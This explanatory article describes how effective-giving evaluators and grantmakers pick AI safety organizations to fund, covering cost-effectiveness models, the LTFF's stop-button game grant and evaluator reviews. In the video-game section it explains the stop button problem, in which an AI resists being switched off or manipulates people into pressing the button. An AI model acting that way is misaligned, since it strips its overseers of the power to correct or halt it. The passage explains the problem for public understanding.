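# How charity evaluators and donor advisors choose which AI safety organizations to recommend

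## Who advises donors on AI safety giving

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. It includes technical research into how AI systems behave and how people can control them, as well as work on the laws and company policies that might govern them. Donations fund part of this work, which is done by charities, academics and independent researchers. Few donors can judge it themselves, because a proposal's merit may depend on a technical dispute about machine learning, and nobody can count the disasters that successful work prevents. So donors tend to rely on organizations that choose for them.

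Most of those organizations belong to a loose network called effective giving, whose members try to send money where each dollar does the most good. They usually group AI with engineered pandemics and nuclear war as global catastrophic risks (GCRs), which could kill or gravely harm a large part of humanity.

### Four roles

A charity evaluator investigates charities and publishes recommendations, so donors can read the reasoning before giving directly to a charity. A grantmaker with a pooled fund collects money from many donors, and its managers then choose the grants. Donors therefore commit to the fund's scope and managers before they know which projects it will support.

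A donor advisor tailors advice to the aims of individual donors, who are usually wealthy. A giving platform handles donations to many charities and funds and passes on other organizations' recommendations.

The term "evaluator" can be misleading. Giving What We Can, which runs a platform, uses it for both charity evaluators and grantmakers, because donors defer to the judgement of both.

### The organizations

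Giving What We Can asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. In *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026), it reported more than 10,000 pledgers and about $80 million a year in recorded donations. It also said it would not evaluate charities itself or advise wealthy donors beyond a call or two.

EA Funds is a grantmaker inside the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. For nine years, its AI safety fund was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000 per grant. EA Funds reported those totals in August 2026, when it announced the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), which has a new team.

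Natalie Cargill founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018. As it explains in *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, Longview mainly serves donors who give more than $1 million a year, offering them teaching, grant recommendations and reports on results. From 2022 to 2026 it also ran the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), which accepted donations from anyone.

Founders Pledge grew out of a European network of technology entrepreneurs in 2015 and asks company founders to commit a share of their wealth to charity. According to its *Empowering entrepreneurs to do immense good*, more than 2,300 people had pledged $13.6 billion by October 2026, and $2 billion had reached the charitable sector.

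GiveWell recommends global health charities and sends no money to AI safety. It is still the standard of comparison, because many donors have its published calculations of the cost of saving a life in mind when they ask for evidence.

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it gives away comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

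Several of these organizations have more than one role. Founders Pledge employs researchers who recommend charities, managers who run pooled funds and advisors who work with individual members. Longview's clients can either grant directly to the organizations it recommends or give to Longview's own funds, so the advisor and the fund manager may be colleagues. Giving What We Can leaves charity evaluation to others but has pooled funds under its own name.

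The organizations also have financial ties and joint projects. Coefficient Giving (2025) describes itself as a major backer of GiveWell and an early supporter of Longview, and Founders Pledge lists it as a funder under its old name. Longview Philanthropy created the ECF in partnership with Giving What We Can, which later evaluated and recommended the fund. Giving What We Can is open about such conflicts of interest and considers some nearly unavoidable in such a small field.

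### Where $100 goes

Suppose a donor gave $100 in December 2023 to the Risks and Resilience Fund, which Giving What We Can had opened the month before as a single default choice for people worried about global catastrophic risks. The donor's only decision was to support work on catastrophic risks rather than, say, malaria.

Giving What We Can pooled the $100 with the rest of the quarter's donations, which came to £15,807.14 and $111,248.24, and in early 2024 sent half to the LTFF and half to the ECF. According to its *Risks and Resilience Fund* page, it split the money evenly because its researchers had evaluated both grantmakers in 2023 and decided to rely on them. Those researchers generally assess grantmakers rather than individual projects.

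Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) were the first people in the $50 donation's path whose job was to read proposals. According to the fund's August 2023 description of its process, one manager took charge of each application, weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could also score it. The fund approved the grant if the average score exceeded a threshold, which had varied between 2.0 and 2.5 but was then 2.9 because money was short. The fund raised its running costs separately, so the whole $50 went to grantees.

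The LTFF's examples of typical grants from that period included $6,000 for a researcher to spend a month reviewing the literature on in-context learning (a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt) and how it bears on safety. The donor's $50 would cover a little over an hour of that work. Another grant, of $62,150, funded tests of debate on simple mathematics problems. Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems by having them argue against each other. The researchers decided for themselves what to read and try, and drew their own conclusions.

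The other $50 went through Longview, whose staff chose the ECF's grants. They favoured organizations whose case most donors would understand, or that would benefit from having many funders.

The donor therefore relied on Giving What We Can to choose good fund managers, and on those managers to choose good projects. Only the managers assessed the AI work itself, and the donor had no contact with them. The LTFF's managers saw this trust as placed in them personally, so when they stepped down in 2026, they closed the fund instead of passing its name to their successors. Their lead explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. For the same reason, Giving What We Can declined to extend its verdict on the LTFF to the TAIF.

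Because the ECF is closing too, the $100 now takes a different route. Under Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, donations that arrived before October 2026 go to the two funds' last grant rounds, and later donations wait for new evaluations. The platform also lists some funds that Giving What We Can has not evaluated, including the TAIF. It labels these "supported" rather than "recommended", a distinction a hurried donor could easily miss.

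### What a fund manager has to estimate

Managers and evaluators share a few ideas about what makes a grant good. The simplest is cost-effectiveness, the amount of good done per dollar. GiveWell's *How we work 1 cost effectiveness* (2023) compares a program that saves a life for $50,000 with one that does so for $5,000. The lower figure is roughly GiveWell's estimate for its top charities.

*Marginal* cost-effectiveness is the cost-effectiveness of the next dollar, rather than the average for dollars already spent. In 2023 the LTFF illustrated it with invented but representative grants, sorted by how much the fund might raise in six months. With $1 million, the managers would pay $120,000 for a machine learning PhD to spend a year on a new approach to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. With $5 million, they would also fund a $15,000 translation of a blog series into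 Spanish. With $10 million, they would also pay $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think particularly impactful. A donor who admires the interpretability grant, but gives when the fund already has $5 million, is paying for a much lower-priority grant.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the grant. If a $10,000 project has a 60% chance of finding the money elsewhere, the grant makes the difference in only 40% of cases, so its expected contribution is worth $4,000. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) mentions bednet distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation considered but did not fund, some of which other funders then funded. GiveWell began adjusting its estimates for this.

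In the 60% of cases where someone else would have paid, that other funder now has $10,000 to spend on something different. *Fungibility* is the degree to which one donor's grant frees another's money in this way. Whether it is a loss depends on what the other funder does with the money. In August 2023, for example, Open Philanthropy offered to give the LTFF $2 for every $1 that others donated. A donor's dollar did one dollar's worth of good if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent the $2 on equally good work, and three dollars' worth if it would have wasted the money. The LTFF was franker about its matching offer than fundraisers usually are, and told donors to give elsewhere if they knew of something better by a factor of between one and three, with the exact figure depending on what they thought of Open Philanthropy's spending.

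*Hits-based giving* means funding many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few large successes to make up for the rest. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* treats a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths as no more promising than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. A manager who makes ten independent bets of the second kind should expect one success, but about a third of the time all ten will fail. A donor therefore can't learn much about whether the manager chose well from a run of failures or a single success. Coefficient Giving also cautions that its estimates are probably too optimistic more often than not, which is a practical reason to prefer the safer grant.

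A *theory of change* is the stated chain of steps by which a project is meant to reach its goal. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* gives the example of a $350,000 grant for a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. Official bodies have to validate the scanner, national regulators have to use it, and the paint market has to change as a result. Coefficient Giving assigns a probability to each step, multiplies, and arrives at an expected cut of 0.16% in the world's lead burden. Even a short chain can have low odds, since three steps with even odds have a one-in-eight chance of all succeeding. For catastrophic risks, where the last step is a small change in the probability of a disaster, Coefficient Giving finds formal calculations for single grants less informative and relies more on intermediate goals and ranked comparisons.

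The last factor is the donor's *worldview*, the values and assumptions behind a recommendation. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a $1 million grant lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred million. That saves 80 lives in expectation among the eight billion people now alive. The same money saves 200 lives at GiveWell's $5,000 a life, so a donor who counts only the living should prefer the health charity. A donor who accepts the same facts but also counts 100 billion people who might be born later gets 1,080 lives from the first grant and should prefer that. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* makes the same point with farm animals, since a cause can be the best available or worthless depending on how much weight they are given.

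A donor's worldview includes factual beliefs as well as values. Some donors care only about people alive today and still give to AI safety, because they think a catastrophe in the next few decades is likely enough to justify it. Giving What We Can leaves such questions and the choice of cause to the donor, and compares evaluators within a cause.

### The size of the field

Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, counted more than 70 effective giving organizations as of May 2026, using Giving What We Can's annual survey. Most have fewer than five full-time staff. Only nine evaluators, including grantmakers, have three or more people working on evaluation or grantmaking: Coefficient Giving, GiveWell, Founders Pledge, the Centre for Effective Altruism (which now owns EA Funds), Animal Charity Evaluators, Longview, the Navigation Fund, Giving Green and the Happier Lives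 Institute.

Apart from grantmakers, Moore found only one impact-focused evaluator of AI risk charities, Founders Pledge. Donors who want advice in this area are therefore nearly always choosing which grantmaker to trust.

The network moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion the year before. Coefficient Giving moved about $1 billion of it and GiveWell $490 million. Founders Pledge moved $300 million, but Moore counts only $180 million of that because the rest went to destinations that no impact-focused evaluator had recommended or funded. Founders who pledge through the organization don't have to follow its research team's recommendations.

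Moore's breakdown by cause is rough and doesn't list AI separately. Coefficient Giving gave about half of its money, some $500 million, to work on catastrophic risks. Everyone else gave about 10% of their $980 million, a little under $100 million. Coefficient Giving therefore gave around five times as much as all the others together, which makes it hard to give to almost any established AI safety group without asking what Coefficient Giving would have done.

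## Why GiveWell's method is not applied: the case of a $100,000 video game grant

In July 2022 the LTFF gave $100,000 to Lone Pine Games, a small company, to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem. An AI system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Rewarding the system for being switched off doesn't solve the problem, because it then has a reason to press the button itself or scare someone into pressing it. The game was meant to explain this to the public and to people working in science and engineering.

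Nearly two years later, Nicolae (2024), a critic posting on the Effective Altruism Forum, searched for the game and found no mention of it online except EA Funds' record of the grant. Lone Pine Games had released one earlier title, a city-building simulator, and since abandoned it. In *Review of Past Grants*, Nicolae calculated that the money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives or paid for around 4,000 cataract operations. Even a finished game might not have added much, since Rob Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, had covered the problem clearly in 2017.

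Nicolae believed that donors gave to the fund expecting "rigorous analysis comparable to GiveWell's standards", and reported finding many grants worse than the one for the game, including some to digital creators who had made very little and to independent researchers who had published nothing. The post didn't list these grants, and Nicolae had picked the game because its recipient was a company rather than a private person, so readers couldn't tell from the post how often such grants failed.

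One commenter objected that the LTFF could never have spent the money on malaria, because its website told donors who cared about global health to give elsewhere. That is a fair defense of the managers, who could only compare the game with other proposals within the fund's scope. But a donor deciding between the LTFF and a malaria charity still has to make the comparison that Nicolae made.

### What the fund managers replied

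Oliver Habryka, the grant's main evaluator, conceded that it looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. He had approved it when effective altruist money was most plentiful and good proposals were hard to find. Some of that money came from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed four months later. He also thought early-stage projects normally fail. He noted that $100,000 buys only two to five months of a competent software engineer's time at market salaries.

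Habryka begged donors not to expect anything like GiveWell's analysis from anyone funding work on the long-term future, and he didn't defend the fund's rigor. "Such analysis does not exist", he wrote, and people who wanted it should stick to global health and not give to the LTFF. He wouldn't recommend that choice, because he thought global health donations did several orders of magnitude less good. That comparison is itself a quantitative claim, though he had just ruled out careful quantitative analysis, and it depends on the kind of rough multiplication set out below.

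Linchuan Zhang, another of the fund's managers, noted that the LTFF's average grant was about $40,000, while GiveWell's was over $5 million, more than 100 times as much. GiveWell could therefore justify far more work on each grant, and Zhang guessed that the difference in effort was proportionally even larger than the difference in grant size.

Grant size can't be the whole explanation, because Coefficient Giving has far more money and doesn't rely much on formal calculations for catastrophic risks either. Zhang had other reasons that also apply to large funders. The field has no randomized trials, it changes quickly, and people often can't tell whether a project makes things better or worse.

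Zhang also saw the LTFF's job differently, as providing seed funding, mainly in AI safety, in the hope that larger funders would take over whatever proved worth expanding. Donors who wanted something more established could give to organizations such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, although Zhang warned that even those were much more speculative than GiveWell's charities. Counting how many of the fund's grantees later won larger grants elsewhere would partly test the seed-funding argument.

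Whether donors had fair warning depended on which page they read. EA Funds' guide to risk described the LTFF's research grants as having a high chance of achieving nothing. But another commenter pointed out that the page where donors chose between funds only noted, in pale text, that the LTFF included speculative opportunities.

### How GiveWell gets from dollars to lives

The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), one of GiveWell's four top charities, buys insecticide-treated bednets for countries with a lot of malaria. On its December 2025 page *Against Malaria Foundation*, GiveWell explains a $96 million grant and uses Nigeria to show how it calculated the benefits. The table shows that calculation for $1 million.

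| Step | GiveWell's estimate | Result for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $20.20 | about 49,500 children |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 22% | about 38,500 additional children |
| Years of protection | 1.2 | about 46,000 child-years |
| Yearly death rate from malaria | 0.68% | about 314 deaths without the nets |
| Reduction in those deaths from nets | 55% | about 170 deaths averted |

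At this stage, averting the death of a young child costs about $5,875. To compare nets with programs that do other kinds of good, such as raising incomes, GiveWell converts all benefits into common units. One unit is the value of doubling a year's consumption for someone living on $2.15 a day. GiveWell values averting the death of a child under five at 116 units. These conversion rates are called moral weights.

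The 170 deaths averted are therefore worth about 19,700 units, or roughly 0.02 units per dollar. GiveWell's benchmark, the good done by giving cash to very poor people, is about 0.003 units per dollar. Counting only the children's deaths averted, nets do about six times as much good per dollar as the benchmark.

Preventing children's deaths accounts for half of the benefits in the model. Preventing deaths among older people makes up another 20%, and the remaining 30% is the higher income that children earn later if they avoid malaria. Including these other two benefits doubles the multiple to about 12. GiveWell then adds 53% for benefits and drawbacks outside the main model, and subtracts 4% for concerns about the charity and 15% for the chance that its grant displaces other funders' money. The final estimate is 15 times the benchmark, or about $4,300 per life saved. GiveWell's bar for funding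 was eight times the benchmark when it made the grant, and has been six times since May 2026.

The 55% has the best evidence. GiveWell bases its estimates of the nets' effects mainly on a review of 23 randomized controlled trials. No trial could produce the 116, which is a moral weight, a judgement about how much an outcome matters. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, by IDinsight, a research organization that studied moral weights for GiveWell, argues that such judgements are unavoidable, because anyone who divides a budget between saving lives and raising incomes is already making them.

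The malaria death rate is also uncertain. GiveWell combines several sources that disagree, and admits that it doesn't deeply understand why. It thinks the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.34% to 1.02%. That range alone would put the final estimate between 7 and 22 times the benchmark, and at the low end the grant would have missed the bar of eight.

GiveWell has even had to redefine its benchmark, which it used to base on a cash program run by the charity GiveDirectly. When GiveWell concluded from new research that the program was three to four times as good as it had thought, it kept the benchmark at about the same value and defined it another way. The Nigerian nets are still 15 times as good as the benchmark, but only about four or five times as good as GiveDirectly's program. GiveWell calls its figures "extremely rough" and advises against taking them literally.

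GiveWell can at least check most of its guesses later. In August 2026 it announced its largest grant ever, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of which Coefficient Giving (2026) provided $212 million. The grant is nearly eight times the total the LTFF gave away in nine years. According to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, the grant will pay for about 92 million nets, half of which nobody would otherwise have distributed, and avert about 67,000 deaths. That is roughly $4,100 per death averted.

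Before making the grant, GiveWell used a large household survey to see how nets had worked in that country. More than 80% of infants slept under a net just after a distribution, but only about 50% did two years later, so GiveWell decided to pay for more frequent distributions in up to five provinces. GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* reports that children born in the year after a distribution had 16% lower mortality than children born just before it, close to the 14% or less that GiveWell's model implied. Even with hundreds of thousands of household interviews, the margin of error on the 16% includes zero, although the evidence was stronger when GiveWell tested all the groups born after a distribution together.

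### The same calculation for an AI safety grant

Suppose again that a $1 million grant to an AI safety project lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. The table shows how the cost per life saved, counting only the 8 billion people alive today, depends on the size of that reduction.

| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life | Cost with a 40% chance of an equal effect in the wrong direction |
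|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | $125,000 | $625,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | $12,500 | $62,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $125 | $625 |

In the last column, the project has a 60% chance of reducing the risk and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount. The expected benefit is 20% of the original (60% minus 40%), so each life saved costs five times as much. If the chance of increasing the risk were 45%, each life would cost ten times as much, and at 50% the project would have no expected benefit.

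To match a health charity that saves a life for $5,000, the grant has to reduce the risk by one in 40 million, or by one in 8 million if it has the 40% chance of backfiring. Two careful people could easily disagree about whether it does, because nobody has the instinct or experience to tell one in 10 million from one in 100 million.

Some of the inputs are reliable. The donor knows what the project cost and roughly how many people are alive. Afterwards, anyone can count the papers published, the researchers trained or, for Lone Pine Games, the games released. Other funders can say whether they would have funded the project. But there are no data on how much a paper or a new researcher changes the chance of catastrophe, or on the chance that the work backfires. Estimates of the risk come from arguments and expert opinion, since no such catastrophe has happened.

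In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who has built many models of this kind, explains that trials can't fill these gaps because they would need several copies of the world, some with the project and some without. Malaria researchers, by contrast, can compare thousands of households with and without nets.

The chance that a grant will backfire deserves more than a token percentage. Sempere observes that people from the community worried about AI helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that those companies' success attracted less scrupulous imitators, so he isn't sure the community has done good overall. In the argument over the video game, a supporter could imagine a player who learns about the stop button, takes up AI safety and helps solve it. A critic described another player, who hears that a charity fund pays for video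 games and wants nothing more to do with people who worry about AI. There is no obvious way to weigh one invented story against the other.

### What modelers have tried

Several people have made estimates anyway. The most detailed set comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research charity that commissioned models in 2023 to help it choose between programs for bringing people into the field. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, without estimating the chance of catastrophe. One such year is a full year of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which means making AI models resistant to inputs designed to fool them.

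The post begins with an invented program that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each student has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who do would spend 58 years on relevant work instead of work with no bearing on safety. Ten students times 2% times 58 years is 11.6 research years, or 58 research years per $1 million.

Modeling real programs requires more assumptions. The modelers counted a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of a scientist. They treated research on trojans (hidden behaviors planted in a model during training) as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. They also assumed that research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, because early work can shape a young field. They compared the student programs with directly funding a very able scientist or PhD student to work on trojans.

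| Program | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| PhD student working on trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Scientist working on trojans for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
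| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |

The estimates are less precise than they look. Most of the assumptions were second-hand guesses, made "following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency. The modelers hadn't discussed the Atlas figures with that program's main organizers. Allowing for delay, changing productivity and people leaving the field made the programs look 20 to 70 times less cost-effective. The same method put a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference at 29,000 research years per $1 million, about 6,000 times the figure for Atlas. Only a limited number of such events are worth holding, so the modelers sensibly didn't conclude that the center should spend its whole budget on them.

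The rankings were more robust than the totals, because changing an assumption would raise or lower most of the programs together. But the student group came first if the modelers discounted future research very heavily and tied for last if they hardly discounted it. The center used the models as one input to choices among similar programs, which seems about right. The models can't help compare a student group with a campaign for new laws, because the method gives no value to work by politicians or lobbyists, and they can't show whether either is better than bednets.

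Sempere did try to get all the way to catastrophe. He judged it too hard to trace the effect of a single researcher, so he started with the whole AI safety community and guessed four things:

- It had reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%.
- It had between 300 and 10,000 members.
- Each member cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- The average career so far had lasted three to seven years.

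From these he estimated that reducing the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point cost between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. With 8 billion lives at stake, that is about $2 to $1,600 per expected life. Even the high end is cheaper per life than GiveWell's top charities, but only because Sempere assumed that the community had achieved at least a 0.01% reduction. If the true reduction were a hundredth of that, the high end would be about $156,000 per life. SoGive, the charity evaluator that commissioned the work, added a note doubting all four of his inputs.

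Rethink Priorities, a research organization, has gone furthest in putting very different causes into one model. Its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model (Rethink Priorities, 2023) compares global health, animal welfare and work on existential risk. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, and the software draws values from those ranges thousands of times to show how much the results vary. Under the default settings, a large AI project had a 97.3% chance of having no effect. Rethink Priorities warned that much of a project's expected value came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs. A donor's answer for AI safety may therefore depend mostly on the ends of the ranges, where guesses are least reliable.

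Mistakes are also hard to spot in this area because nobody knows what reducing existential risk by one basis point should cost. Sempere reports that the model's defaults assume a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. The correct conversion is $133 million to $333 million, about eighty times as much. Anyone would notice an error that large in the price of a bednet.

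In 2026 Rethink Priorities began using a newer model to allocate donations. Its Cross-Cause Fund, announced in May, pools donations and divides them among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks (Rethink Priorities, 2026). The model accounts for donors' moral weights and attitudes to risk. It rates each fund by how much good an additional dollar would do in the kinds of work the fund supports, so the managers of those funds still choose individual AI projects.

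Another model from 2026, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, estimates that one additional early-career researcher is worth as much as a few million dollars a year in donations to GiveWell's charities. Its author calls the inputs very conservative but warns that the result is very sensitive to some whose values nobody knows.

Economists instead ask how much safety is worth paying for. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) describes the reasoning of the economist Charles Jones, who starts with the $10 million that US regulators generally use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person. This is a strong argument for spending a lot on AI safety if the risk is anywhere near 1% and money can reduce it, but it doesn't help anyone choose a grant. Sempere illustrates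 the difference between what something is worth and what it costs with headphones, which he values at $6,000 or more but can buy for under $500. He suspects that funders have often confused the two and overvalued speculative projects as a result.

### Why donors rarely see such estimates

In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi asked on the same forum, in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, whether anyone published cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety charities. Several people who advise donors or make grants replied, and they mostly agreed that nobody did so regularly. Michael Dickens, who researches where to donate, said anyone could produce a rough number, but readers would dispute the inputs, and changing them would radically change the answer. He still thought people should make such estimates more often.

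Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, gave the speed of the field as a reason not to apply GiveWell's method. One study GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, about two and a half times as long as ChatGPT had existed when she wrote. An estimate for a group that works with one political party could lose most of its value after an election. She also doubted that enough small and medium-sized donors would act on published numbers to justify the work.

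Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, gave reasons that have less to do with evidence. He said AI safety is a small field where reputations travel by word of mouth and few people want to criticize colleagues publicly. Large advisors also gain little from publishing their analyses, he said, since they can show them to their own donors and will get funding anyway. A Longview employee replied that Longview does use cost-effectiveness estimates when advising donors. So advisors may make estimates that they don't publish, but a donor who can't see the calculations can't dispute the inputs.

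Chen and Marcus Abramovitch later published a cost-effectiveness analysis of YouTubers who cover AI safety. In April 2026 Chen said Manifund had no more such analyses planned. Sempere wrote his thresholds several years before he posted them, and doubts he would do such work now, given how funders make decisions.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested in the same discussion that evaluators first state a worldview and then estimate what an additional $1 million would do if that worldview were correct. This wouldn't supply the missing data, but it would let donors see which disagreements matter. A donor who thinks catastrophe is unlikely could ignore the estimates meant for someone who expects it within ten years.

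Hits-based giving still requires a fund to estimate how likely each success is and how much it would be worth. To match $5,000 per life saved, a $100,000 game has to save 20 lives in expectation, which means reducing the risk of extinction by one in 400 million. If the game has a one in ten chance of being finished and widely played, it must reduce the risk by one in 40 million when it succeeds. Nobody can verify that reduction, but the one in ten chance is an ordinary forecast about a software project. A fund that wrote down such forecasts could learn within a few years whether they were accurate.

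Commenters on the game grant disagreed about which kinds of failure a fund should accept. One thought it reasonable to gamble on whether a video or game would become popular, but not on whether it would be made at all. Habryka's comparison with startups implies that even producing nothing is a normal result. Another critic worried that if a fund expects most grants to fail, its managers will never treat any particular failure as a mistake they can learn from.

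Even a popular game's effect on AI safety may be hard to judge. An earlier game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days, but an LTFF staff member knew of nobody who had started working on AI safety because of it. Someone else knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through the game, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. They could have learned more about the game's effect by asking people in the field what led them to it, as Open Philanthropy's survey already did.

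### Checking what past grants achieved

Nicolae mainly asked for a thorough review of the fund's first seven years. A commenter who had looked into this in 2022 found that EA Funds had received about $50 million and made hundreds of grants without publishing any assessment of the results. Another commenter remembered one evaluation of the LTFF that covered only about two dozen grants. Habryka agreed that the lack of published assessments was a pity, and said that public retrospectives would be among his top priorities if he had more time.

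The fund asked grantees for progress reports every six months, but it hadn't tied payments for the game to milestones. A staff member said that setting milestones could double the time it took to evaluate an application. The fund could recover money in some circumstances, and the staff member would have been much more willing to demand it back if Lone Pine Games had spent it on something else. As far as the fund knew, the developer had worked the promised hours.

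Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting and evaluation, suggested that a fund like the LTFF might reasonably spend 2% to 8% of its budget on assessing grants, but warned that donors might not like it. Another commenter proposed spending 2% on an outside evaluator. Assuming a budget of $1 million a year, the commenter estimated that this would provide $60,000 to evaluate three years of grants, enough to pay for four to six months of work. The LTFF gave away nearly four times as much per year on average, so 2% would have been more than $230,000 over three years.

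Spending 2% to 8% of an average LTFF grant of about $42,000 on evaluation would provide around $850 to $3,400. At the rate implied by the $60,000 proposal, that would buy between one and a half and six days of an evaluator's time. The evaluator could find out whether the grantee had done the promised work, and perhaps ask a specialist if it was any good, but nobody could establish in a week whether the work had made a catastrophe less likely.

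Some commenters wanted simpler evaluations. One proposed an automatic form that would show grantees their original application and ask how much of it they had achieved, with random audits to discourage false answers. Another didn't trust grantees to grade themselves and preferred a cursory outside check on whether each project had happened. A third wanted managers to label long shots in advance, so that nobody could call a grant a long shot only after it failed.

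GiveWell itself has only recently begun to review its past grants systematically. *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) acknowledges that its staff hadn't always reviewed them as well as they should have. GiveWell now typically reviews a grant two to three years after making it. Its review of earlier net distributions in the Democratic Republic of the Congo directly informed the $276 million decision. Any seed funder could expect a much smaller benefit from studying a $40,000 grant.

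A small fund benefits most from reviewing many grants together. The LTFF could have compared established researchers with newcomers, or technical work with public communication, and shifted its money accordingly. One of its managers said in 2024 that the fund had commissioned some retrospective work but was unhappy with the results. He hoped to find a better approach in the second half of that year, starting with broad categories such as technical research, governance and training. He said communication projects like the video game wouldn't feature much because the fund had spent so little on them.

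## How Giving What We Can evaluates other evaluators

From late 2023, Giving What We Can recommended the LTFF and the ECF based on its own reviews of the two funds. Before that, it kept a list of "trusted evaluators" and passed on their recommendations. It had chosen these evaluators based on factors such as their reputation within effective giving and whether their stated approach seemed to suit its donors.

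### The StrongMinds dispute

The weakness of this arrangement became public around New Year 2023, in an argument about StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression in Africa with group therapy. Giving What We Can had labeled StrongMinds "top-rated" because Founders Pledge had published a favorable evaluation of it in 2019.

*StrongMinds should not be a top rated charity yet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the evidence was too thin for a top rating. The charity's last four quarterly reports each showed patients' scores falling by 13 points on a 27-point depression questionnaire. But people who had no therapy improved too, and the charity's own trial found that the treatment accounted for only about 4.5 points. Founders Pledge had used the lower figure, though the post argued that another of its assumptions roughly doubled the estimated benefit. StrongMinds had also stopped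 publishing follow-up data after its early trials, despite saying it would continue.

Founders Pledge's research director, Matt Lerner, replied with details that donors couldn't have learned from the "top-rated" badge. He said the 2019 report was out of date, and that his team had since re-evaluated StrongMinds and still recommended it but hadn't published the new evaluation. The team now estimated that StrongMinds was about six times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's cash transfers, and Founders Pledge recommended charities to its members if they beat GiveDirectly. Lerner added that StrongMinds wasn't competitive with GiveWell's top charities.

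Sjir Hoeijmakers answered for Giving What We Can. He had co-written the 2019 report while working at Founders Pledge, so he knew the evidence unusually well but was hardly neutral. He saw no reason to remove the badge. His team was too small to check individual evaluations and would overrule a trusted evaluator only in exceptional cases.

Another donor then suggested giving the badge only to charities with a current public evaluation. Many people give to a named charity because they don't want to rely on a fund manager's private reasoning, but trusting the badge meant relying on it. For another top-rated charity, Giving What We Can linked to a single paragraph about a $50,000 grant.

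Hoeijmakers rejected the rule because it would have left almost nothing to recommend in mental health or work on the long-term future. He wanted to show donors the best places to give, even when nobody had published the case for them. In his experience, donors almost never read public evaluations, and writing one could take up half the time of an investigation. But he accepted that private reasoning created a real accountability problem. He said this was one of the main reasons for his team's plan, announced at the end of 2022, to review the evaluators and read private documents that donors couldn't see.

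After its first reviews, Giving What We Can stopped using recommendations from evaluators it hadn't reviewed, including Founders Pledge. This removed the basis for StrongMinds' badge, although nobody had settled whether the critic was right about the therapy.

### How a review works

In 2023 the researchers chose two evaluators in each of three causes: global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. They asked 16 effective giving organizations, mostly national fundraisers, which evaluators they didn't yet rely on but might after a favorable review. According to *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023), six named Longview. Only the Happier Lives Institute, which rates charities by their effect on people's reported wellbeing, got more votes.

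The researchers also preferred evaluators that their own donors already used. The team explained in a Giving What We Can question session that November that this helped the LTFF and hurt the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund run by Founders Pledge. These were reasonable ways to make a few reviews useful to many people, but they favored funds that were already popular. A fund that hadn't yet been reviewed couldn't be recommended, however good it was.

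Each review began with a long list of questions, which Townsend published in full. A few were about the evaluator's worldview, such as whose interests it counts and how it weighs them against each other. The rest were about the quality of its work:

- How many charities drop out at each stage of the process?
- How many mistakes do the evaluator's cost-effectiveness estimates contain?
- Could the organization's fundraising goals influence its research?
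- How have the organizations it recommended performed since?

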